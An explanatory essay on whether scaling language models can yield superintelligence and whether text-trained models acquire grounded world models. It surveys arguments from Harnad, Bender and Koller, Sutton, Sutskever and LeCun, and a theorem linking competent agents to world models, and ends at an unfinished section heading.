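# Can Scaling Alone Produce Superintelligence, and Do Language Models Have Grounded World Models?

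## The two questions and the terms they use

A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of text and then usually learns further from human feedback and rewards. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Much of the progress in these models has come from scaling, which means using more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) with broadly the same method. Deep-learning researchers disagree about where scaling leads, and their disagreement involves two questions that people often treat as one.

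The sufficiency question is whether more raw intelligence is enough to produce superintelligence. It might come from scaling today's methods, or from AI systems that take over the work of improving AI. People who answer no think something else is also needed, perhaps a new way of learning or years of practice and experiment in the real world.

The world-model question is whether a network that learns mostly from text ends up with an internal model of the world, or only with a very good model of how people write. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, who split almost evenly on whether some text-only models could, given enough data and computation, understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

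### Learning to drive

A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online publication Transformer. Another Transformer article, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, reports that Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions of simulated ones. It also notes that language models have been trained on the books about driving but still cannot drive a car.

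A language model asked what happens when a car with worn tyres brakes hard on a wet bend will probably give a sound answer. The world-model question is whether that answer comes from something inside the network that represents the car, the road and the grip between them, or only from patterns in how people write about skids. If the network has such a representation, changing "wet" to "dry" should change the grip it represents and therefore the skid it predicts. The sufficiency question is whether a model that was far better at reasoning could drive a car well after an afternoon's practice, or whether somebody would first have to collect another few million miles of driving data.

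The answers to the two questions are related. A learner doesn't have to discover on the road what it already knows about friction and traffic from text, so a yes to the world-model question makes a yes to the sufficiency question easier to believe. But one answer doesn't settle the other. A person can know everything about traffic and still be very bad at using a clutch. A toddler has almost no model of traffic but is able to acquire one, and some 15 years later will need only those 20 hours to learn to drive.

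### How developers make a language model

The network consists of layers of simple units. Every connection between units has a number called its weight. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, transforms the sum and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce a measure of error called the loss.

In the first stage, pretraining, the text arrives in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average, over the training text, of

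−log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a model's loss is 0.69 when it gives the actual next token a probability of one half, 4.6 when the probability is one in a hundred, and zero when the probability is one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe corpora that often contain trillions of words from websites, books, articles and code. The dominant design is the transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to refine the representation of each token by drawing on the others. Attention can thus link "it" to "the class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy".

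Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, first on example prompts with good responses, and then on rankings in which people place its more helpful, honest and harmless answers higher.

Developers have also added reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The model tries a mathematics problem or a programming task, a program checks the result, and training rewards success. Transformer credits this with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long analysis from Google DeepMind, reports that over the past year such later stages have started to match or overtake pretraining in the computation they use. Most of what a model knows still comes from pretraining, so "trained mostly on text"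 is still a fair description of where its knowledge comes from, though it describes less and less of the computation. Reinforcement learning also differs in kind from training on text, because the model learns from results such as whether a program runs or crashes.

A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training. Hernández-Lobato (2026) explains in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* that a fact or correction from a user goes into the prompt, which the model re-reads with every request, and is lost when the request ends. A learner driver, by contrast, is slightly changed by each lesson. Researchers are working on exceptions. Hernández-Lobato proposes a network that generates some of its weights from the live conversation, and *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edits its own weights.

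### What "world model" can mean

In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting on any of them. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the term "world model" to this proposal. Several fields have since adopted the term, and it now has at least four meanings.

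**A record of the current state.** Roboticists use "state" for a complete description of the world at a given moment, including every object, position and velocity. Agents don't see the state directly. They get observations, such as light reaching an eye or readings from a sensor, and have to work out the rest. A driver who remembers a cyclist now hidden behind a parked van is keeping a record of the state.

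**A rule for how states change.** *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) separates state from dynamics and writes the latter as

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ)

so that the next state depends on the present one and on the action the agent takes. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, give a version with probabilities, p_θ(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ), in which a network with parameters θ predicts the next state, the next observation and the reward. Where the state is partly hidden, the network must first infer it from the history of observations and actions. In reinforcement learning this is more or less all that people mean by the term. The driver needs it to judge where the cyclist will be in two seconds' time.

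**A coherent causal model that supports "what if" questions.** Mitchell describes a street scene with people and a dog, as a driver might see it. A human viewer can guess why everyone is behaving as they are, and can predict what would happen if an approaching driver honked loudly. Mitchell compares this kind of model with weaker ones using a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT. The lowest level is a look-up table, which holds memorised answers to a fixed set of queries. The next is a map of the solar system, which shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show their future positions, but not how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Answering that question requires a simulator that models the forces between the bodies.

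"World model" can mean **a product that generates video or interactive scenes**. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, sorts these into renderers, simulators and planners. Renderers, such as Google's Genie 3, output pixels for people to look at. Simulators output geometry and physics that a program can compute with, and planners output actions. World Labs' Marble, which makes explorable three-dimensional environments, is a step towards simulation. Its successor, Atlas, came out on 12 November 2026, according to the company's *Research & Insights*. These systems are separate from language models. Neither the quality of a street they generate nor a chatbot's inability to draw one is evidence of whether the chatbot understands streets.

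Much of the disagreement comes from switching between these senses. One researcher finds a record of state inside a network and calls it a world model. Another, who thinks a world model must support answers to "what if" questions, denies that the network has one. Both may be right, since they are using the term differently. Millière and Buckner give a minimal definition: the relations among a network's internal states mirror the relations among the things they represent, and the network's success at its task depends on this mirroring. The usual test case is Othello-GPT, a small network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Millière and Buckner also distinguish two stronger requirements that a definition might include. One is that the model be globally coherent, respecting the constraints of the whole domain rather than combining local rules. The other is that the system be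 able to use the model "offline" to run through possible futures before it acts.

Andreas suggests asking which questions a given model can answer, and how much work its user must do to get the answer. That seems a better starting point than asking whether a network "has" a world model. It also exposes a gap in the idea of a world model. A map needs a reader, and Mitchell admits that what plays that role inside a brain or a network is poorly understood.

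### Grounding

Grounding is the connection that makes an internal symbol or representation refer to something in the world, and not only to other symbols. Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of the grounding problem in 1990. Someone who tries to learn a language only from a dictionary in that language goes in circles from one unknown word to the next, without ever reaching the things the words name. A network that learns only from text appears to be in the same position.

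Philosophers who want a naturalistic account of representation have mostly settled on two conditions, which Millière and Buckner call information and use. The needle of a fuel gauge meets the first because it reliably varies with the fuel in the tank, and the second because something downstream, in this case the driver, relies on it. A representation must also be able to be wrong. A stuck gauge is wrong about the tank because its job is to show the fuel level, and the designer gave it that job. It is harder to say what job a state inside a trained network has, since training selected that state for whatever helped to reduce the loss. It takes an argument to show that this amounts to a job of tracking the world.

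A system can therefore have either grounding or a world model without the other. People build detailed, consistent models of fictional worlds and can answer "what if" questions about them. The gauge is tied to the real tank but models nothing else.

### Raw intelligence and superintelligence

Raw intelligence here means the ability to reason and learn, apart from the data, practice, experiments and resources it works with. Rafael Rafailov of Thinking Machines Lab was referring to this ability when he predicted, as VentureBeat reported, that the first superintelligence will be "a superhuman learner".

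The best-known formal measure is due to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It scores an agent π by its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ. Nobody can compute the score, so it is a conceptual tool rather than a test. Genewein and colleagues point out that the theoretical agent with the highest score is a learning algorithm. This matters for the sufficiency question because the fair comparison is then with a language model's architecture and training procedure, not with the finished, frozen network.

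Tom Davidson applies the same distinction in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the learning algorithm AlphaZero could master either game. "More raw intelligence" may mean a more capable trained network, or a better learner that could produce many such networks from less data. An argument against one may not apply to the other.

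Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every important cognitive domain. AlphaGo does not qualify because it is superhuman at only one board game. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must do it perhaps ten times faster. They define human-level AI as only about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Whether scaling alone can produce superintelligence depends on how strict the definition is and on what counts as a single system. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and they find it hard to deny that enough fast copies of a human-level system would count.

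### Who answers what

The two questions give four combinations of answers. Few people have explicitly answered both, so some of the placements here are approximate.

| | Text training gives a grounded world model | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **More raw intelligence is enough** | OpenAI, roughly | Tom Davidson, with a reservation |
| **Something else is needed** | Ilya Sutskever | Yann LeCun |

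LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". In July 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*) and was building an alternative at his company, AMI Labs. He thinks scaling language models will fall short, but he does not think machines in general will.

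Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shows that someone can believe language models learn world models without believing that scaling alone will produce superintelligence. He says that a network that learns to predict text accurately "is learning a world model", because the text is a projection of the world. But he also regards 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that has ended, and thinks the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

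Davidson expects AI to automate AI research and then to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does. He says that trained networks generalise badly. He does not deny that they contain grounded world models, but his argument doesn't depend on them. He also allows for some real-world data, about as much as a person learns from, so "enough" slightly exaggerates his view.

In the sources, the remaining combination appears more as a bet by companies than as a position argued by individuals. Quanta Magazine describes OpenAI and Google DeepMind as betting that a world model will form by itself inside a network given enough data, though that data includes video and 3D simulations as well as text. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Google DeepMind fits less well, since its chief executive, Demis Hassabis,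 sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

A person can also move from one row to the other depending on how strictly they read "today's methods". Genewein and colleagues see fairly broad agreement that the current approach will not reach even human-level AI without additions such as continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use. They class those additions as evolutions of the current approach and reserve "paradigm shift" for new architectures or training procedures. Someone who counts continual learning as part of today's methods can therefore say those methods are sufficient, while a stricter reader who expects the same developments says they are not.

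Even if Sutskever is right about text, the sufficiency question stays open. The model inside the network might record states well but be unable to answer "what if" questions. Even if it can answer them, it can only be built from what people have written down, so it could represent friction accurately and still lack information about the brakes of a car that nobody has tested. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, applies this point to AI research. He argues in Transformer that much of the necessary skill is known only to individual people and unrecorded, or depends on studies that nobody has run. Frozen weights add to the difficulty, because a model that discovers such things in use does not retain them. Davidson answers that a sufficiently efficient learner could gather what it lacks within a few months. That claim is about how fast a future system could learn, and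 it could be false even if today's networks have excellent models of the world.

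## Arguments about what can be learned from text

Several well-known arguments about whether language models have world models are based on what goes into training, not on examining a trained network. Millière and Buckner warn against one mistake in such reasoning, the redescription fallacy: concluding that a language model only predicts tokens because training rewards it for predicting tokens. Evolution similarly rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people do many other things. The better arguments identify something that text lacks. Stevan Harnad thinks text lacks contact with the things that words name, while the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller think it lacks what speakers intend. Richard Sutton thinks it lacks the consequences of one's own actions, and Yann LeCun thinks it lacks most of the data that people get through their senses.

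### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* considers two versions of learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. In the first, the learner already speaks another language. This is hard, but people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar, and Harnad thinks they succeed only because they already know a first language and have knowledge of the world. In the second, the learner has no first language, and Harnad thinks the task is impossible. His premises are that a symbol system handles its tokens purely by their shapes, that the shapes are arbitrary, and that looking up a token only yields more tokens. He concludes that any meaning the tokens have comes from the people who interpret them, as with the words in a book.

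Harnad's remedy was to tie a basic vocabulary to the senses. A neural network would learn which features of an image on the retina mark out horses and which mark out stripes. "Zebra" could then be defined as "horse" plus "stripes", and someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight. Much of a language could therefore be learned from text, because Harnad thinks that once the basic words are connected to the world, the rest can inherit that connection through descriptions. A model that has learned from captioned photographs has something close to the sensory grounding he proposed.

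In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that representing words as vectors does not by itself connect a text-only model to the world. They are answering the obvious reply that the model's tokens are not arbitrary, since the network turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training moves the vectors of words with similar uses close together. They accept this difference, but argue that relations among vectors are still only relations among vectors, so the model has replaced a merry-go-round of symbols with "a carousel of numbers". They also object to Harnad's remedy, because it ties words to images inside the same system without explaining what ties the images to the world. Harnad partly concedes this when he writes that an image on the retina no more means a horse than the image in a camera does.

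Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), applied the worry to language models. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use it to convey. To understand is to recover i from e. Their argument then runs:

1. Meaning connects the form of language, such as marks on a page, to something outside language.
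2. A language model, by their definition, learns only from predicting strings, so it receives nothing but form.
3. Form does not carry enough signal to recover the connection.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it reads.

Only the third premise needs support, and Bender and Koller support it with a story. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in that speaker's place. It manages small talk. But when the other islander describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, and falls back on "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks the islander, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't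 help. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

This argument has failed as a prediction about behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that newer models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Bender and Koller thought that an octopus that hadn't learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep this up, but that is true only if memorising is the only alternative to learning meaning. They also considered a possible counterexample, translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages with no paired sentences. If these became as accurate as ordinary systems, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest one could instead infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. One could likewise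 infer that answering the catapult question doesn't require understanding, but then the argument no longer identifies anything a model will be unable to do.

Their example from programming shows more clearly where the third premise goes wrong. They imagine a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and must then predict what a program will output. They call this test "ridiculous" because the code contains no record of what happens when it runs. But they concede that real code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner could get some meaning from these if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. It isn't clear why the developer has to do anything. A unit test is a line of text specifying, for example, that a sorting function given 3, 1, 2 must return 1, 2, 3. A network that works out what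 the function does will predict the end of that line better than one that doesn't, so training favours it. Ordinary prose also pairs procedures with results, though less neatly, as when a recipe is followed by complaints about how the cake turned out.

Further training weakens the argument more directly. Bender and Koller restrict it to systems that learn only by predicting strings, and they agree that photographs paired with text, or records of which conversations succeeded, could teach some meaning. The argument therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that was also trained on captioned pictures and on graded results from running its programs. They cite some evidence that pictures may not be enough. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from a recording. Television gave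 the Dutch children pictures but nobody to interact with. But these findings are about children and may not apply to language models, which train on several trillion words, far more than any child has read.

### Whether a model's words refer to anything

One philosophical reply to Harnad doesn't require a model to have images or a body. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know very little about it, but they still refer to it when they use the term. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained this by a chain of use. Someone names a thing, others learn the word from them, and later speakers can refer to the thing even if they know almost nothing about it or are wrong about it. According to Millière and Buckner, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that because a language model learned its words from people whose words refer, its words can refer too if it counts as a member of their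 linguistic community.

Most of the disagreement is about that "if". Kripke required a speaker to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person who passed it on, and it is doubtful that a language model intends anything. Millière and Buckner report several ways around this problem. Koch argues that the model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build it to continue past patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement, arguing that children and people who repeat a name mechanically still refer with it. Lederman and Mahowald compare language models to libraries, whose contents have meaning because people wrote them. They acknowledge a difficulty for their view, which is that a model can draw a picture with typed characters and invent names for its parts, and no chain of earlier use connects those names to the parts.

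*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues for the opposite conclusion from two premises. The first is that the same words can express many different things, so only a speaker's intentions can determine which of them an utterance means. The second is that language models lack the necessary intentions and other attitudes. The first premise is hard to deny for a sentence like "I'll meet you at the bank". But if the argument is right, a network could contain a perfect simulation of the planet and its sentences would still mean nothing. So whether a network's sentences have meaning doesn't tell us whether it has a world model.

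Coelho Mollo and Millière look at the network's internal states rather than the text it produces. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, including links between words and sensory images, links among words, and the common ground that speakers establish in conversation. Only what they call referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, answers Harnad's question. To be grounded in this sense, a state inside the network must carry information about the thing and have the function of carrying it, as the needle of a fuel gauge does. The needle gets its function from a designer, while a network state gets one if training preserved the state because it carried that information.

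Text can satisfy the first condition indirectly, since people write about a world that affects them. Experiments that Coelho Mollo and Millière review found that GPT-3, given the numerical codes for a few colour words, could work out roughly the right codes for others, so the model had picked up how colours relate to one another. Such a resemblance in structure would not be enough by itself, because it is easy to find some mapping between almost any two sets of things. For the second condition, they rely mainly on the later stage of training, in which developers reward accurate answers. States that help the model produce true statements survive this training because of how the world is, so when the model produces a false statement, those states have failed to do what they were selected for. More tentatively, they think training on prediction alone could satisfy the second condition in narrow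 domains such as board games.

The main argument is weak where it relies on human raters, because they reward what they believe to be true. If they all share a mistake, training preserves whatever internal states reproduce it, and one could say that those states have the function of tracking the raters' opinions. Automatically checked outcomes largely remove this problem, because whether a program crashes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Adding images does not remove it, and Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. A robot that merely carries out a language model's instructions adds nothing to what the model's states are about. In a later blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière treat recent robot models such as Gemini Robotics differently, because training preserves some of these models' internal states for leading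 to successful actions. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting under the post, objects that engineers also tune the states of an ordinary industrial controller until it behaves well. It seems best to accept the comparison. If a controller's reading can be about the temperature of a boiler, then reference requires little, and a language model may have it without having much else.

### Predicting people and predicting events

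Knowing what "uranium" refers to is no use for predicting what uranium will do. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, thinks language models cannot do the second thing. He made the case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*:

1. Knowledge of the world consists of expectations that events can prove wrong, and that the learner then corrects.
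2. A language model's expectations are about what a person would say. What the world will do in response is a different matter.
3. In normal use, nothing tells the model whether it said the right thing.
4. So it has no ground truth, and what it has learned is not knowledge, nor even a useful first guess.

Patel replied that a model will predict how a user will respond if you ask it to. Sutton agreed, but said that the model will not be surprised if the user does something else, and will not change. Patel pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem will sometimes stop, write that its approach is wrong and start again. He also suggested that next-token prediction consists precisely of predicting and then updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, "not what the world will give them in response to what they do".

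Patel's argument is the stronger one in this last exchange, at least for pretraining. Suppose a sentence in the training text begins "He braked hard on the wet bend and the car". The next word, "skidded", is both what the author wrote and what the car did. Wherever people report events, predicting the report involves predicting the event. But reports can be wrong or selective, and then predicting them is not the same as predicting what happens. People rarely write about driving round a wet bend without incident, and Bender and Koller mention four-legged dogs as a case where how often something is written about may not match how common it is.

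Sutton could make the stronger argument that the model only reads about what other people did. Someone who learns from accident reports that cars with snow chains crash more often may conclude that chains cause crashes, when the real cause is snow. A driver who tries the same road with and without chains will learn that the chains aren't to blame. Text does contain reports of experiments, so a reader can learn some of this secondhand, but only from experiments that someone has thought to do and write up.

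The first premise combines two claims, that a language model has stopped learning and that it learned nothing. The model's weights do not change when something unexpected happens, which shows the first but not the second. A geologist who lost the ability to form new memories would still know geology. Sutton's other reason for wanting learning to continue is what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance.

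Checked outcomes matter more to this argument than to any of the others, since they supply the ground truth that Sutton says is missing. When Patel brought up models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton allowed that such a model can have a goal, finding the proof. But he called mathematics a special case, closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves. Language models have since proved conjectures that were open for decades, which does not refute him, because he had already made an exception for mathematics. It is harder to say how far that exception extends. When a model runs a program that fails, or requests a web page that does not load, the error shows what happened rather than what a person would say. Captioned photographs help less, because they are still other people's records, but the next frame of a video does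 show what happened next.

Patel asked Sutton more than once why a language model couldn't be the starting point for a system that then learns from experience. Sutton granted that nothing rules this out in principle. His objection is based on history and on his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he argued that methods built on human knowledge keep losing to general methods that make better use of growing computation. In the interview he speculated that researchers get locked into the approach that uses human knowledge. He may be right, but this is a forecast about research programmes, and it does not depend on language models having no ground truth.

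Patel and Sutton also disagreed about how children learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that no one could work out by reasoning alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this account but called imitation a small thing on top of trial and error. Even so, imitation passes on real knowledge about seals in this case, and the people who copied the first hunters needed much less feedback from the world than those hunters did.

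### To predict the text, model its source

Sutton says that a language model mimics "things that have a model of the world: people". Ilya Sutskever starts from much the same observation but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that the next word depends partly on facts about the world and about people, so rules about wording can predict it only up to a point. Predicting it better requires keeping track of those facts, so a network trained to predict well enough will come to model what produced the text. His example is a detective novel in which the detective, on the last page, is about to name the criminal. Working out who committed the crime helps the network predict the name.

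Predicting the culprit's name correctly barely changes the loss, which is an average over all tokens. In a novel of 100,000 tokens with eight equally likely suspects, going from a guess to certainty lowers the loss on that one token by ln 8, or about 2.1, and the average for the book by about 0.00002. A network could imitate the author's prose almost perfectly and never solve a crime. A defender of Sutskever can answer that keeping track of who was in the library also helps to predict hundreds of earlier words, and that even small gains matter over trillions of tokens. Both points seem right, but they make the conclusion a matter of degree. The argument gives a reason to expect better models of the world as the loss falls, but it doesn't establish how low the loss must go before a network represents any particular fact.

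Reinforcement learning with checked answers, by contrast, can reward a model only for naming the right suspect, so the quality of its prose doesn't affect the reward.

A second problem is that text reflects people's errors. Predicting the next paragraph of an astrology column requires a representation of what astrologers believe. A network may also represent what astronomers believe, but it can predict text well without favoring either set of beliefs outside the contexts where each appears. Training for accuracy rewards it for favoring the astronomers' beliefs.

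Sutskever and his opponents both describe text as a projection. Sutskever regards it as a projection of the world, while Bender and Koller regard it as a projection of speakers' intentions and think it hopeless to reconstruct those intentions from it. Many objects can cast the same shadow, and the octopus is roughly in the position of someone who sees only one, because it has only two people's conversation to learn from. Hundreds of shadows from different angles can determine a shape quite exactly. Physicists, insurers, novelists and learner drivers have all written about wet roads, and each of them adds an angle, as do photographs. Anything that leaves no trace in the record remains out of reach.

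### LeCun's two calculations

LeCun thinks that the record leaves out most of what a small child knows. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun argues that text alone will not produce human-level intelligence. He reasons that a child has seen as much data in four years as the largest text collections contain, and that most of it concerns things people rarely write down, such as how objects fall and what happens behind them. A training corpus of 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, comes to 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. Reading it at 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day would take more than 300,000 years.

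The usual reply is that visual data are highly redundant. By this count, an infant who stares at the ceiling for one second receives as much data as two long novels contain. If 99 per cent of the visual stream only repeats what came just before, about 10¹² bytes remain, roughly a hundredth of the text. LeCun's side makes the good point that learning depends on redundancy. When a ball rolls behind a chair and comes out on the other side, the view is predictable, and a network that predicts it has learned something about balls. Text with all its redundancy removed would look like random noise, and a learner could learn nothing from it.

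Both points are correct, and together they suggest that bytes are the wrong unit. People who are blind from birth receive none of those 10¹⁴ bytes, yet they understand the world well. They do hear, touch and act, so their case fits Sutton's emphasis on experience better than a count of visual data. In reinforcement learning, checking an answer provides a single bit, right or wrong, but those bits have contributed a great deal to recent progress.

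Developers already train models on images and video, which could address a shortage of visual data. Even with that data, LeCun objects to the training method. He thinks a network should predict abstract features of a scene rather than every pixel, and has designed an architecture called JEPA to do so. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an extreme case, a model that learns to continue complete recordings of people's lives, including everything they saw, heard and did. It would have far more information about how the world works than a text model. But it would still be predicting recordings of other people's lives, and they consider the difference between the two models one of degree.

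LeCun's other calculation is about answers rather than training data. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it cannot recover from, independently of the other tokens. The probability that an answer of n tokens is right is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1 per cent and n is 500, this probability is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. For 10,000 tokens it is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. LeCun concludes that a system that writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong in long answers, and that more training can only delay this.

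The algebra is correct, but neither assumption holds for real models. Errors are not independent, because most tokens in an answer follow almost automatically from the ones before, and the risk is concentrated where the model chooses a method or a key fact. If an answer of 500 tokens contains ten such choices, each with a 1 per cent risk of error, it will be right 90 per cent of the time. Models can also correct errors partway through an answer, as in Patel's example of the model that writes "Oh wait" and starts again. If a model corrects 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate e falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, and the chance of a correct answer at 500 tokens rises from under 1 per cent to 95 per cent.

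An outside check helps even a model that never notices its own mistakes. If LeCun's figure of 0.7 per cent is taken as the chance that one attempt is correct, and a program can pick out any correct answer, a model that tries 500 times has about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Reinforcement learning on checked answers also rewards a model for noticing errors, whereas pretraining mostly shows it finished text whose author has already removed them.

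Although a model can abandon a bad line in a proof, the formula does apply where mistakes are permanent, as when a car leaves the road. Even then, e should include only uncorrected errors. A driver constantly makes small steering errors and corrects nearly all of them within a second or so by looking at the road.

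## Theorems linking competent action to a model of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must encode an accurate model of its environment, whatever its design or training. This contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that all intelligent behaviour could work without such a model. He held that the world is its own best model and an agent only has to keep looking at it, much as a driver who keeps correcting the steering by eye needs to remember very little of the road.

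Richens and colleagues argue from what an agent can do, so their argument doesn't depend on settling the dispute over what text contains. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby are often credited with a similar result from 1970, that any good controller of a system must be a model of it. But Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in that theorem could be a rule to take the same action in every state.

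### Competence at many goals

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent sees the whole state at every step and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

The simplest goals are to reach a state, or to take an action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

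An agent is a policy π, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It counts as competent if, for every goal ψ up to depth n,

P(π achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy achieves ψ)

An agent with δ = 0.2 succeeds at least 80 per cent as often as the best possible policy. It can still fail often at hard goals, since the best policy would mostly fail at them too.

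The theorem is that anyone who can put goals to such an agent and see its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimates form a world model in the sense of a rule for how states change. They become more accurate as the agent fails less often or handles longer goals.

### Recovering the model from an agent's choices

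The method is like offering a gambler a series of bets to find out what odds they believe in. For example, an old car might have two states, engine off and engine running, and two actions, turning the key and switching off. When the engine is off, turning the key starts it with probability p = 0.3. Switching off always works, and the other combinations change nothing. An investigator who doesn't know p can recover it from a competent agent as follows.

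1. The investigator picks the transition to measure, here from off to running by turning the key, and a number of attempts, say ten.
2. With the engine running, the investigator sets an either-or goal. The agent may turn the key first and then get at most k starts in ten attempts, or switch off first and then get more than k. The first action simply commits the agent to one of the bets.
3. The investigator repeats the question for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes the first action each time.
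4. The estimate of p is the smallest k at which the agent bets on "at most k", divided by ten.

The number of starts follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

| k | At most k starts | More than k starts | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Switch off |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Switch off |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Turn the key |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Turn the key |

The best agent changes its bet at k = 3, so the estimate is 0.3. It would change at the same point for any p between about 0.26 and 0.36, which limits the precision. With 100 attempts, the range shrinks to 0.296 to 0.306.

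An agent with δ = 0.5 might change its bet at k = 2, 3 or 4, because at k = 2, for instance, the worse bet is still more than half as good as the better one. Longer goals make up for this imprecision, but they may have to be very long. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy, the bound on the error in p falls to 0.01 only when the goal involves 21,000 attempts, which gives it a depth of 42,001.

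Simpler bets also work. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, uses choices between a run of successes and a run of failures. If each start succeeds with probability p = 0.30, the best agent would rather bet on three failures in a row (probability 0.34) than on one success, but would rather bet on one success than on four failures in a row (0.24). These two choices alone are enough to infer that p is between 0.28 and 0.32.

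Richens and colleagues tried a similar shortcut on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. Even so, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from about 0.16 for agents with 500 steps of experience to about 0.03 for agents with 10,000. These agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the method can extract an existing model but provides no evidence about agents built without one.

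### What the theorem leaves open

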